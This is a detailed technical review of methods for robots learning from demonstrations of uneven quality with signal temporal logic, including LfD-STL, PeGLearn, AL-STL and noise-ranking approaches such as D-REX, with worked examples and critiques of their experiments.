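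In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Puranic divided the car's positions and speeds into a 50-by-50 grid and used two optimal demonstrations, again from Q-learning. The average number of steps varied more with Puranic's method than with ordinary Q-learning, but its worst average was better than ordinary Q-learning's best. Both demonstrations were optimal, so this experiment did not test learning from demonstrations of uneven quality.

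Two of the printed formulas can't be exactly what the programs used. The speed requirement for the grid is "eventually t ≤ T", which every recording satisfies at time 0, so the program presumably measured arrival time instead. The Mountain Car formula requires the distance to the flag to be at most 0, which gives a successful run a robustness of exactly 0 and would make all its rewards 0. The published reward maps aren't blank, so the program presumably used a small tolerance.

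### The comparison with maximum causal entropy

Puranic compared LfD-STL with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a version of the maximum-entropy method that allows for chance events. The table gives the number of demonstrations each method used and its average time to infer the rewards.

| Task | Demonstrations, LfD-STL | Demonstrations, maximum causal entropy | Seconds, LfD-STL | Seconds, maximum causal entropy |
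|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 grid | 3 | 70 | 2.62 | 3.77 |
| 7-by-7 grid | 5 | 150 | 2.74 | 6.81 |
| FrozenLake, 4 by 4 | 4 | 150 | 2.81 | 3.96 |
| FrozenLake, 8 by 8 | 5 | 800 | 3.11 | 13.18 |
| Mountain Car | 2–3 | 10–20 | 2.95 | over 60 |

The demonstrations for maximum causal entropy were all optimal or nearly so, while most of the LfD-STL sets were of mixed quality. On these figures, LfD-STL needed about 3 to 160 times fewer demonstrations.

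But the two methods received different information. Maximum causal entropy must infer the obstacles' locations from where demonstrators go, so it needs demonstrations that cover the grid. LfD-STL has the obstacles and the goal in its formulas. Even its time limit comes from a shortest-path search, which already solves the task in a grid without chance events. The table therefore mainly shows how many demonstrations a written specification can replace.

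A fairer test would also train a robot on the specification without demonstrations. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner train agents this way on six specifications, so this baseline is feasible. If the baseline did as well as LfD-STL on the small grids, the demonstrations would add little there.

The comparison on the task with two goals is similarly unbalanced. LfD-STL found a safe route through both goals from two good but suboptimal demonstrations, while maximum causal entropy failed with 300 demonstrations. The reward in maximum causal entropy depended only on the robot's current cell, not on whether the robot had already visited the first goal. LfD-STL received a list of the goals, trained a policy for each possible order, and chose the one that scored best on the soft requirements. Training a policy for each order works for two goals, but ten goals have more than 3.6 million orders.

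For the 5-by-5 grid, the dissertation also doesn't state how good a reward had to be to count as recovered, and it gives 40, 50, 60 and 70 demonstrations for maximum causal entropy in different places. Much of the comparison relies on whether the inferred reward map looks like the true one. Comparing how the trained robots behave would be more informative, because Ng and colleagues' theorem implies that two maps can look quite different and still lead to the same behaviour.

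When Puranic assesses behaviour, he checks it against the specification that produced the rewards. He acknowledges that if the formulas don't match the real task, the robot will learn to satisfy the formulas instead. Checking against the same specification can't detect a robot that keeps much more clearance than its users want, because extra clearance only raises the score.

The experiments do not vary how noisy the demonstrators are, and no demonstrator is asked to exaggerate. There are too few bad demonstrations to show how performance changes as their share grows. The results show that one or two collisions in a small set of demonstrations need not spoil the learned behaviour when the formulas already identify the collisions.

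### Chance events and unseen states

*Learning From Demonstrations Using Signal Temporal Logic in Stochastic and Continuous Domains* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) extended LfD-STL to tasks with chance events and continuous positions. The dissertation describes both extensions.

Suppose the robot makes a random move instead of the chosen one with probability p. The method first raises the size of each demonstration's score:

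adjusted score = score / (1 − p)^(L−1)

The denominator is the probability that a robot repeating the demonstrator's actions passes through all L states. It is meant to keep the robot closer to the demonstrated path when its moves are less reliable. Neighbouring states that a random move could reach also get some of the reward, in proportion to the probability of reaching them. If a random move from a good path could end in an obstacle, the obstacle therefore gets a positive reward. Puranic recognises this and relies on the added margin or on further demonstrations to correct it.

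The adjustment strongly favours long demonstrations. With p = 0.2, it multiplies the score of a 9-state demonstration by about 6 and that of a 17-state demonstration by about 36. If both started with the same score, the longer one would end up with about six times the reward. A person who swings wide of an obstacle usually takes more steps, so exaggeration can raise the reward through both the margin and the length. A time limit lowers the score of slow demonstrations, but only by a fixed amount per step, while the multiplier grows exponentially.

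Puranic tested this version on a 5-by-5 grid with p = 0.2 and four demonstrations from one user. The game sometimes moved the user to an unintended cell without warning, and the user continued from there. This is the closest the experiments come to a noisy demonstrator, but they used only one noise level, so they can't show how performance changes as noise increases. The trained robot reached the goal in about 81% of 100 trials. Puranic doesn't report how often the best possible policy would succeed, so it is unclear whether the failures were due to bad luck or poor learning.

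Maximum causal entropy needed about 300 optimal demonstrations in this grid and over 1,000 in the stochastic 8-by-8 FrozenLake. In the grid, maximum causal entropy gave a positive reward to an obstacle that LfD-STL, whose specification included the obstacle's position, correctly penalised.

In a continuous space, two demonstrations almost never pass through the same state. The method therefore treats each recorded state as the centre of a normal distribution, draws samples around it, and gives each sample a reward that depends on how probable it is. A neural network then learns to predict rewards from these samples, including for states that no demonstration visited.

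In the test, a simulated car had to reach a goal, stay 3 units from obstacles and remain within a 30-by-25 area. Eight demonstrations were recorded with a steering wheel or keyboard. Six were good, but the car drove through a pothole in one and left the road in another. The predicted rewards matched the positions of the goal, the obstacles and the boundaries.

This match is weak evidence that the network learned from the demonstrations. Its inputs included a label marking each position as an obstacle, the goal, open road or outside the area, so it needed to learn only one typical reward for each label. Puranic varied the assumed noise and the number of samples per state, but these are settings of the method and don't describe the drivers. For the car, Puranic reports maps of rewards but no test of how a car trained on them would drive.

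### Repairing demonstrations instead of ranking them

There seems to be no independent replication of LfD-STL, but its developers soon identified two limits. According to the dissertation, drawing the priority graph by hand becomes infeasible with many requirements, so they inferred the graph from demonstrations instead. In 2023, Puranic and colleagues noted that LfD-STL fixes its rewards before training, so nothing the robot discovers later can improve them. Others, including Karagulle and colleagues, have since worked on learning the weights.

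In the closest recent successor, from 2026, Puranic and colleagues did not rank demonstrations. They used an optimiser to replace each violating demonstration with the nearest motion that satisfied the specification and that the robot could roughly follow. They left satisfying demonstrations unchanged, whatever their robustness margins. The robot then received extra rewards for staying near the positions in this repaired set, calculated as differences between values of a potential function.

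A demonstrator who swings very wide therefore ranks no higher than one who passes at a moderate distance. The wide demonstration stays in the data, though, and can guide the robot during training. The robot's main reward also comes from robustness, so larger margins may still influence what it finally learns.

Experiments on this method used 50 demonstrations per task. In grid worlds, the robot learned faster and ended with better results than one that received only a sparse reward. In a simulated single-robot driving task, robots trained with this method and robots trained with a reward written by experts reached the goal in every test, with similar penalties for hitting or crossing obstacles. With two robots, both methods again always succeeded, but the penalty was 47% lower with the repaired demonstrations.

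LfD-STL is not among the baselines, so these experiments don't show whether repair works better than ranking. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents or from agents with no penalty for collisions. These agents' mistakes may differ from those of a person who is clumsy with the controls or deliberately leaves too much room.

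## Simulation experiments that infer priorities from demonstrations

PeGLearn (Performance-Graph Learning), published by Puranic and colleagues in 2022, replaces the hand-drawn priority graph in LfD-STL with one built from the demonstrations' margins. It keeps LfD-STL's rule for turning scores into rewards.

### From margins to weights

PeGLearn starts from a table with one row per demonstration and one column per requirement. Each entry is a margin, normalised with tanh. The algorithm has five steps:

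1. For each demonstration, sort the requirements from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Draw an arrow from one requirement to another if the first margin exceeds the second by at least a threshold ε. The strength of the arrow is the difference.
3. Average the strength of each arrow over all demonstrations, counting a missing arrow as zero.
4. Where arrows run both ways between two requirements, subtract the weaker from the stronger, and keep the remainder if it is at least ε.
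5. Derive the weights from each requirement's number of ancestors and a softmax, as in LfD-STL.

Here are two demonstrations of a task with three requirements: stay in the workspace, avoid the obstacle and reach the goal.

| | Workspace | Obstacle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins in the first demonstration | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Margins in the second demonstration | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average margin | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
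| Weight before the softmax | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight after the softmax | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The first demonstration alone would give the weights 3, 2 and 1. The second reverses the order of obstacle and goal. Averaging gives an arrow of 0.15 from obstacle to goal and one of 0.05 in the other direction. Subtracting the smaller from the larger leaves an arrow of 0.10 from obstacle to goal, which stays because it exceeds ε = 0.05.

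Apart from the effect of ε, this method ranks the requirements by their average margins. The final graph can't contain a cycle. Puranic and colleagues argue this only for pairs of opposing arrows, but it also holds for longer cycles. The true differences around a cycle add up to zero, and dropping small differences changes each average by less than ε, so the arrows in a cycle can't all reach ε.

The weights depend only on the order of the averages, so averages of 0.31, 0.20 and 0.09 would give the same weights as those in the table. If an arrow connects every pair of requirements, the top one receives at least 63% of the total weight, however many requirements there are. The weights also jump when the difference between two averages crosses the threshold ε. With two requirements, the weights are 50% each just below ε, and 73% and 27% just above it.

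### Easy requirements and important ones

Puranic describes the arrows as running from higher to lower priority. This reading assumes that a demonstrator's performance accurately reflects their intentions. Puranic and colleagues state this assumption and, because of it, also give every demonstration equal weight.

PeGLearn's assumption that a larger margin indicates a higher priority fails when a requirement is easy to satisfy. Suppose a person steers a robot along a path with margins of 0.4 m for the obstacle, 0.1 m for the goal and 0.2 m for the workspace, which is bounded by a wall. PeGLearn ranks avoiding the obstacle first. If someone moves the wall back by 0.7 m and the person drives exactly the same path with the same priorities, the workspace margin becomes 0.9 m and PeGLearn ranks staying in the workspace first.

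The normaliser in the Boltzmann model would discount a margin that nearly every available path shares, but PeGLearn has no counterpart to it.

The way a formula is written can also decide the ranking. The margin for reaching a goal can't exceed the tolerance around it, so demanding more precision is likely to make the requirement look less important. In PeGLearn's driving-simulator test, the formula for keeping a safe distance uses a signal that is 0 when the car is safe and 1 when it isn't, so the best possible margin is 0, however careful the driver is.

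Hard requirements lose the most weight when the demonstrators are clumsy. In an example with six demonstrations, all six have a workspace margin of 0.9 and a goal margin of 0.1. Three avoid the obstacle with a margin of 0.4, and three hit it, with a margin of −0.8. The average obstacle margin is −0.2, so avoiding the obstacle ranks last and gets a weight of 0.09. A collision then scores 0.55, only slightly below the 0.66 for a safe run. With a hand-drawn order of obstacle, goal and workspace, the same collision would score −0.43. Because the inferred order gives the collision a positive score, the LfD-STL reward rule would reward the robot for hitting the obstacle.

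An exaggerated margin raises a demonstration's score in two ways, because the margin itself is larger and because it increases the weight on that margin. Suppose three people leave obstacle margins of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0 m, which tanh turns into 0.10, 0.29 and 0.96. All three have normalised margins of 0.3 for the workspace and 0.1 for the goal. Including the third person moves the obstacle from second to first in the ranking and raises its weight from 0.24 to 0.67. The third person's obstacle margin therefore contributes 0.64 to their demonstration's score, instead of the 0.24 it would contribute under the lower weight.

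Sensor noise biases a minimum or maximum, and averaging over more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't remove that bias. Noise lowers the score of an "always" requirement, which safety usually is, so PeGLearn will tend to rank safety too low when recordings are long and noisy.

Puranic and colleagues also ran PeGLearn on ratings instead of margins. In a public dataset of robotic surgery, an expert had rated eight surgeons on six criteria, from 1 to 5. In the knot-tying graphs, compared with the intermediate group, the most experienced group did better on overall performance than on respect for tissue. Puranic and colleagues suggest that experts often operate several times in a row and so concentrate on performance and flow, while trainees attend more to tissue. But a lower rating for a skill doesn't show that the surgeon cares less about it, because the rater may have been stricter about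 tissue, or gentle handling may be harder to do well.

Margins are better evidence of priorities when requirements compete. A driver who arrives late in order to pass a cyclist at a wide distance has given up time for clearance, which is some evidence of what the driver values. PeGLearn doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the driver gave up nothing for the extra clearance.

### What the ordering theorem guarantees

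PeGLearn's theorem guarantees that a demonstration at least as good as another on every requirement never gets a lower total score. This is true of any weighted sum with positive weights, and the softmax ensures that PeGLearn's weights are positive.

The same guarantee holds for equal weights, random positive weights and PeGLearn's weights assigned in reverse order, so the theorem isn't evidence that the inferred priorities are right.

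When there are many requirements, few pairs of demonstrations can be ranked without knowing the weights. If the margins were independent and ties never occurred, one of two demonstrations would be better on all n requirements with probability 2/2ⁿ, which is about 6% for five requirements. In the other 94% of pairs, each demonstration would be better on at least one requirement, so the ranking would depend on the weights.

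### The mobile robot

The most demanding PeGLearn experiment used a simulation of the MiR100, an industrial mobile robot. The robot had to reach a goal while avoiding three obstacles, and the simulator placed the robot, the goal and the obstacles at random in every episode. The robot's state had 20 dimensions, including 16 distance readings from a laser scanner.

Puranic and colleagues produced 30 demonstrations by training a reinforcement learning agent on an expert's reward function and recording it at different stages of training. In 15 of them, the agent hit an obstacle or failed to reach the goal in time. The five requirements were to reach the goal, stay within the forward speed limits, stay within the turning speed limits, avoid obstacles and finish in a reasonable time.

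They then trained robots on PeGLearn's rewards and on rewards written by experts, with two learning algorithms, and tested each robot in 100 trials.

| Learning algorithm | Success with PeGLearn's rewards | Success with expert rewards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79% | 81% |
| D4PG | 90% | 93% |

With 100 trials per robot, chance alone could easily produce gaps of two or three points. The inferred rewards worked about as well as the expert ones, even though half the demonstrations had failed. The learning algorithm seems to have made more difference than the reward.

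This is good evidence that the whole system tolerates failed demonstrations, but weak evidence that PeGLearn found the right priorities. The speed limits matched the robot's capabilities, so the robot could hardly break them, and keeping to them is not evidence of its priorities. The limits still received weights, which depended on how close to them the robot tended to drive. The obstacle formula, as printed, requires every distance reading to stay above zero. A distance can't be negative, so even a collision gets a margin of 0.

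Puranic and colleagues don't report a comparison with equal or random weights, which would have tested the priorities directly. If the five requirements seldom conflict, many different weightings would lead to much the same behaviour. In grid worlds where 20% of moves went astray, robots succeeded in 80% of trials with PeGLearn's graph and 81% with a hand-drawn one, but this experiment also lacked a test with a bad graph.

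### Replacing the demonstrations

PeGLearn infers its weights once, before training begins. In 2023, Puranic and colleagues introduced AL-STL (AL stands for apprenticeship learning), which repeats the inference during training and gradually replaces the demonstrator's behaviour with the robot's own.

The method starts with a pool of trajectories that contains only the demonstrations. In each cycle, PeGLearn infers weights and rewards from the pool, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot, and the robot produces a new batch of trajectories. If the batch scores better than the pool, the method updates the pool. One version merges the two sets and keeps only the trajectories that score above the pool's previous average. In most of the manipulation experiments, the new batch replaced the pool instead, so no demonstration remained after the first update.

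The score used for these comparisons also guides the training itself:

score = sum of margins − λ · sum of pairwise differences between margins

The constant λ is at least 0 and less than 1. Puranic and colleagues explain the second term with two trajectories whose margins are [3, 0, 1] and [2, 1, 1]. Both sets of margins sum to 4, but the second trajectory is more balanced. The table adds three cases.

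| Margins | Sum | Pairwise differences | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 0, 1] | 4 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 2.2 | −1.4 |
| [2, 1, 1] | 4 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| [3, 1, 1] | 5 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| [−1, 2, −1] | 0 | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 | −1.8 | −5.4 |
| [−1, −1, −1] | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The last two rows come from the same paper, which uses them to show why minimising the differences alone would be a mistake. A robot would then rank failing all three requirements above failing only two. Adding the sum of margins solves this problem only if λ is below 0.5, and at λ = 0.9 the robot still ranks failing all three higher.

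In the third row, the margins [3, 1, 1] are at least as large as [2, 1, 1] in every component, but they score lower at λ = 0.9. AL-STL's objective can therefore also break the ordering that PeGLearn's theorem guarantees.

Puranic and colleagues prove that each update raises the pool's average score. For example, if five trajectories average 1.0 and five new ones average 1.5, the merged set averages 1.25, and discarding everything at or below 1.0 raises the average further. The result is correct, but it follows from accepting only better batches. It doesn't show that the next round of training will produce a better batch, or that the demonstrator would prefer higher-scoring behaviour.

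### Does balance limit exaggeration?

The balance term might discourage a robot from leaving too much room, since one very large margin increases the differences between margins. We can measure how strong this effect is by taking the derivative of the score with respect to one margin.

| Requirements | λ | Largest margin grows | Middle margin grows | Smallest margin grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | +0.1 | | +1.9 |
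| 3 | 0.3 | +0.4 | +1 | +1.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.8 | +1 | +2.8 |

With n requirements, increasing the margin of the best-satisfied one lowers the score only if λ is above 1/(n − 1). This can't happen with two requirements, since λ stays below 1. As λ approaches 1, the score for two requirements approaches twice the smaller margin, which is twice the ordinary robustness of their conjunction. The reaching and cube tasks described below used two requirements and λ = 0.9, so their objective was close to this limit.

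But the balance term doesn't limit how high the margins rise together. Raising every margin by 0.1 leaves the differences unchanged and increases their total by 0.1 for each requirement. In the ideal outcome that Puranic and colleagues describe, every requirement has the same, maximum margin. For someone who wants only a small surplus on each requirement, this spreads exaggeration across the requirements instead of limiting it, and only the normalisation bounds stop the margins from growing.

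The term does help when requirements compete. Suppose a wider swing around an obstacle takes more time. With two requirements and λ = 0.9, once clearance is the larger margin, the swing would need to add 19 units of clearance to make up for each unit of time margin it uses.

The repeated inference also erases the demonstrators' priorities from the weights. On the FrozenLake grids, the weights started unequal and converged to 1/3 each, and in a surgical task with two requirements they also became equal. Puranic and colleagues expected this, since PeGLearn gives equal weights to requirements with equal margins. The equal weights mean that the robot now satisfies the requirements equally well, whether or not the demonstrators considered them equally important.

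### Manipulation tasks

Puranic and colleagues tested AL-STL on four simulated manipulation tasks with five demonstrations each. They generated the demonstrations by training agents on expert rewards, as they had for the mobile robot. One of the five demonstrations failed in the cube task, and two failed in the door task.

| Task | Success in tests | Demonstrations listed for inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations listed for imitation learning |
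|---|---|---|---|
| Move a robot hand to a target | over 99% | 50 | 50 |
| Move a surgical tool to a needle | over 99% | 100 | 100 |
| Place a cube | 96% | 16 | 20 |
| Open a door | 100% | 16 | 100 |

The counts in the last two columns come from other papers. Puranic states that the training conditions for the cube and door tasks were identical except for settings specific to the reward model. Still, the advantage is smaller than it appears in the table, because the 16 demonstrations are the count for OPIRL, which used between 4 and 16 on both tasks. Its training on the door task was less stable with 4.

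The experiments also don't test AL-STL without demonstrations. The specification for the cube task defines where the cube must end up and how quickly, which is nearly the same as the test for success. A robot that can explore for ten million steps with that information may not need many demonstrations. The FrozenLake comparison is also uncertain, because the AL-STL experiments report that maximum causal entropy needs at least 50 demonstrations on the small grid and 300 on the large one, while Puranic's earlier comparison used 150 and 800.

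Two further experiments in the dissertation included hazards, with three requirements and λ = 0.5. A mobile robot reached its goal among eight hazards in 98% of trials, with a mean hazard cost of 28% (29% in the table of results). A robot arm on a moving base closed a drawer in every trial, with a mean hazard cost of 19%. Robots trained on expert rewards had similar costs. Including safety in the specification didn't make the robots avoid every hazard, though some hazards in the first task may have been unavoidable because the simulator placed them at random.

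### When the specification leaves something out

The analysis of AL-STL assumes that the specification accurately represents the task. The cube experiment suggests what happens when it doesn't. The robot picked up the cube and placed it at the target when the target was above the table, but pushed or dragged it when the target was on the table. Puranic and colleagues present pushing or dragging as acceptable behaviour that the robot may have discovered for itself, and it probably is acceptable for a cube.

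Dragging would be a mistake if the cup were full or the table top delicate. A demonstrator might lift the cup every time, but if no requirement mentions lifting, dragging scores just as well, and better if it is faster. Once the robot's own trajectories have replaced the demonstrations, the pool contains no examples of lifting. The next reward comes from trajectories in which the robot drags the cup, so further cycles can reinforce the error.

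The version that merges old and new trajectories offers limited protection for habits that nobody thought to write down. It keeps a demonstration only if its score is above average, and a slow, careful lift may score below that. The original LfD-STL derives its rewards from the demonstrations throughout training, which limits how far the robot can improve on them but preserves some of these habits.

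### Margins as limits

Cho and Oh's *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) predates all of these methods and uses margins differently. It considers cars that can't obey every rule at once, for example when a parked vehicle blocks the lane and the only way past is across a double yellow line. Its method learns from expert drivers how far each rule should hold in each situation, although the papers on PeGLearn and AL-STL both describe it as needing priorities in advance.

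For every moment in a demonstration, the method records the lowest robustness of each rule over the next few steps. It then uses Gaussian process regression, which predicts a value and its uncertainty from similar cases, to estimate that lowest margin in new situations. The controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and chooses the cheapest plan that satisfies

ρ(rule) > r for every rule

where r is the predicted margin. A positive r demands some room to spare, and a negative r allows the car to break the rule by a limited amount. If the prediction is very uncertain, the controller sets r to 0, which means ordinary compliance.

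In the blocked-lane simulation, Cho and Oh found that r for the centre-line rule was positive while an oncoming car was close and negative when the way was clear. The car therefore waited and then crossed the line. For the rule against leaving the track, r stayed positive almost everywhere. This is stronger evidence of priority than PeGLearn's averages, because the expert had to give up one rule to make progress and chose which one.

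The method also treats extra room differently. It uses the demonstrator's margin as a minimum and gives the robot no incentive to exceed it. If three drivers in the same situation leave margins of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0 m, the regression predicts roughly their average, 0.8 m. The exaggerated 2.0 m margin therefore still raises the minimum well above what the other two drivers chose.

Careless demonstrators are a greater danger here, because accidental violations look the same as deliberate ones. If an expert clips an obstacle, the controller learns that clipping is allowed. Cho and Oh assume that their experts know which rules take priority, and they set the lowest allowed r for the obstacle to 0 by hand. They report mostly maps and example trajectories, including one on a simulated stretch of a Los Angeles highway, and give no success rates to compare with those of PeGLearn or AL-STL.

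Few later methods seem to infer priorities among STL requirements from demonstrations alone. Fahim and colleagues cite LfD-STL but learn the formula instead of priorities. The demonstration-only objective of Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay comes closest, but it can leave every weight at its upper limit, in which case the weights express no priorities.

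## Other ways of handling demonstrations of uneven quality

Robustness is one possible sign that a demonstration is good. Researchers have also judged demonstrations by how much effort the motion took, how performance falls when random errors are added, and how several demonstrators differ. Others correct failed demonstrations or allow for recording errors instead of grading demonstrations.

### Repairing failed trajectories

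The repair method that Puranic and colleagues published in 2026 assumes that a failed demonstration lies close to a good one. To find the nearest satisfying motion, it minimises the total displacement between the original states sₜ and the repaired states s′ₜ:

Σ distance(sₜ, s′ₜ)

The repaired trajectory must have the same number of steps and obey a simplified model of how the robot moves.

The specification is a temporal behaviour tree, so it can contain choices such as "reach at least two of the goals A, B and C". Deciding which goals to reach, and when, makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program, which can take a very long time to solve exactly. Where possible, the method makes these choices in advance. For an "or", it keeps only the alternative with the largest robustness, which leaves a linear program that is quick to solve. If that program has no solution, the method tries other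 choices until it runs out of time.

Robustness therefore still affects how the method interprets a failure. Suppose a task accepts either goal A or goal B. A person heading for B passes 1 m from A and stops 2 m short of B. The path has higher robustness for reaching A than for reaching B, so the repair bends it towards A, although the person wanted B.

Because the number of steps is fixed, an incomplete recording may be impossible to repair. The version of the five-step demonstration that stops after step 3 moves 0.7 to 0.8 m closer to the goal at each step. To come within 0.2 m of the goal in the same three steps, it would have to cover 0.9 m per step, so a repair exists only if the motion model allows that speed.

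The smallest correction also tends to stop right at the limit. If the robot passes 0.4 m from an obstacle and the limit is 0.5 m, the smallest correction moves it to 0.5 m, which leaves a margin of zero. The repaired set can then contain former failures with zero margin alongside an untouched demonstration that stays 1.9 m away.

All the positions in this set go into one pool, which defines two potentials that guide the robot. One is exp(−distance to the nearest position in the pool), and the other penalises the robot for straying beyond a fixed distance from the pool. The first equals 1 at every position in the pool, however many people passed there, so an exaggerated route counts the same as the usual one.

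Each repair took under one second on a 10-by-10 grid and under three seconds in the driving tasks, where 20 hazards appeared in random places. Puranic and colleagues acknowledge that, because the layouts are random, a position repaired for one may conflict with another. This may be why repair didn't reduce the penalties for a single robot, though it did for two. The baselines included an algorithm with a separate network for safety costs, but none built potentials from the unrepaired demonstrations, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the repair.

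### Explaining a detour by its cost

Chou and colleagues use only successful demonstrations and treat a costly detour as evidence of a requirement. A small example shows how a detour reveals a limit. A robot moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0) through one intermediate point (1, y), and an unknown rule requires y to be at least d. The cost is the sum of the squared step lengths, 2(1 + y²), which is lowest for the straight path at y = 0.

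A demonstrator who chooses y = 0.5 has paid for a detour. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard test for whether a solution is locally optimal, explain why:

- The path obeys the rule: y ≥ d.
- The rule can push the path only if the path touches the limit: λ(y − d) = 0, where λ ≥ 0 is the strength of the push.
- The push exactly balances the saving from a shorter path: 4y − λ = 0.

At y = 0.5 the last condition gives λ = 2. Since λ isn't zero, the path must touch the limit, so d = 0.5. One demonstration is enough to find the limit, whereas d cancels in the Boltzmann model with a linear margin.

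A robustness score would also rise with y, but it would rise the same way if the limit were 0.3 or 0. The cost adds the information that the person had a reason to stop at 0.5.

People rarely minimise a cost exactly, so Chou and colleagues also have a relaxed version. Every demonstration must still obey the rule, but the other two conditions become penalties to minimise. If one person chooses y = 0.7 and another y = 1.9, the relaxed version returns d = 0.7, because any larger limit would rule out the first path. One moderate demonstration is therefore enough to correct an exaggerated one. If everyone swings out to 1.9, d is 1.9, and if one careless person passes at 0.4, d drops to 0.4.

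The same reasoning can recover the order of a task's steps. In one experiment, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. On one floor plan, the most efficient route passed the coffee machine before the goal, so the learner couldn't infer that the order mattered. On another, going to the goal first would have been more efficient, but the demonstrator doubled back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, so the learner inferred that the order was required.

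Conversely, behaviour that takes no extra effort is not evidence of a requirement. In the cup-delivery test, both demonstrations passed through a region where the robot could have handed over the cup. The learned formula left this region out because passing through it didn't lengthen the motion. PeGLearn has no safeguard against mistaking such behaviour for a requirement.

Chou and colleagues reject a whole formula when a trajectory with much lower cost satisfies it, so the result depends on how much extra cost they allow. In the small example, the path with y = 0.7 has a cost of 2.98. If the allowance is 1.7 times the optimum, as in the cup-delivery test, only a trajectory with a cost below 2.98/1.7, or about 1.75, can reject a formula. Even the straight path has a cost of 2, so the test can't reject the formula with no limit. The path with y = 1.9 has a cost of 9.22, and the test rejects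 every limit below about 1.3. With a tolerance meant for clumsy demonstrators, a modest detour can therefore fail to provide evidence of a limit while an exaggerated one still does.

The method can also learn what the demonstrator was minimising. From four demonstrations of a simulated quadrotor inspecting a building, it recovered the formula, the regions and the cost weights exactly, in 44 minutes. With one demonstration, it misidentified one of the regions to visit as the building. In *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson later taught a physical robot arm a delivery task in the same way. Their 2020 paper leaves two problems to future work: failed demonstrations labelled as successes, and extra cost that people accept to reduce risk, as when a cautious person leaves extra room.

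### Allowing for errors in the recording

Fahim and colleagues assume that the behaviour was right but that up to k values in each recording may be wrong. The learned formula has to fit only one possible version of each recording. With two true-or-false propositions, two time steps and k = 1, a recording has five possible versions: the original and four with one value flipped. The learner also needs examples of undesired behaviour, and it may leave a preset fraction of the recordings unexplained.

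The number of versions grows quickly with k. A recording of 100 steps with three propositions has 301 versions at k = 1 and about 335 million at k = 4, though there are fewer to consider if the user knows roughly where the errors are. In the experiments, the errors affected one proposition within a window of one to four steps.

Because the data are true or false, clearances of 1.9 m and 0.7 m look the same, and exaggeration has no effect. The method is also sensitive to the duration of a violation but not its depth, the opposite of robustness with the ordinary minimum. Staying 1 cm too close for five steps changes five values, while a collision that lasts one step changes one. With k = 1, the learner can therefore treat the collision as a recording error but not the near miss.

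The results are modest. In a simulated heating and cooling system, the true rule was that the air conditioning must be on one step after the room is hot and occupied. In three of four tests, the method instead learned that the air conditioning is on only when the room is occupied, which reverses the rule's direction and omits the temperature. An earlier learner, given the same hints about which propositions matter, found the same formula in one of the tests in under a second, while the new method took 27 seconds.

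Fahim and colleagues also tried six common patterns and report that they partly recovered the temporal relationships in five. However, two of the six learned formulas contain no temporal operator. For example, when the pattern was "x₀ is never true", the method learned only that x₀ is false at the start.

### Ranking by added noise

An older approach needs neither a formula nor labels. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced D-REX, which creates its own bad examples:

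1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run the copy while replacing each action with a random one with probability ε, and repeat this for several values of ε.
3. Rank the runs by ε, with less noise counted as better.
4. Fit a reward function that gives higher totals to less noisy runs.
5. Train a robot on that reward.

Step 4 uses the Boltzmann model with two options, so the probability that run i is better than run j is exp(Rᵢ)/(exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)), where R is a run's total reward. Brown and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise makes the copy worse.

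D-REX copies the demonstrations without identifying the bad ones. The copy performs about as well as the average demonstration, so each failure lowers the level from which the learned reward has to extrapolate. With demonstrations from partly trained agents, the final agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks. A simulated running robot scored 973, compared with 188 for its demonstration. In the game Q\*bert, the agent scored over 22,000 by exploiting a known loophole, while the best demonstration scored 850.

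Whether D-REX learns to reward clearance from an obstacle depends on where random actions lead. In a narrow passage, noise causes collisions, so trajectories with less noise have more clearance and the learned reward can favour it. A demonstrator who exaggerates clearance will strengthen this effect. In an open room, a robot that moves at random may never get near the obstacle. The noisier trajectories then have more clearance, and the reward may favour getting close. D-REX ignores a margin that is the same at every noise level, such as the distance to a far wall, and so avoids PeGLearn's mistake with easy requirements.

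*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) criticizes D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels. It proves that, with three runs, D-REX's ranking loss puts the middle reward halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0, 1 and 100% therefore give the same rewards as 0, 50 and 100%, though 1% noise should hardly matter.

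Their own method, self-supervised reward regression, starts with a reward and a policy from inverse reinforcement learning. It adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting runs with the initial reward, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against noise. It then trains a new reward function to reproduce the curve. Across ten simulated tasks, such curves explained 99.6% of the variation in true performance, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption. In a table-tennis test, a physical robot returned the ball 32% faster than the person who taught it, with 40% more topspin. That is an improvement if the person wanted the fastest return. The initial reward also comes from the demonstrations, so if everyone swings wide unintentionally, the method can't use the curve to detect the mistake.

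In their AL-STL paper, Puranic and colleagues object that the link between noise and performance is only empirical and lacks formal reasoning. This is fair for the S-shaped curve, but less so for D-REX. Brown and colleagues show that if the copy chooses the best action with probability β, the expected number of poor actions in T steps is about

T · (1 − β(1 − ε))

With β = 0.6 and T = 100, the formula gives 40 poor actions without noise, 70 at ε = 0.5 and 100 at ε = 1. It assumes many possible actions, one best action per state and independent states. It also weights all errors equally, so a wrong turn beside a cliff counts the same as one in an open field.

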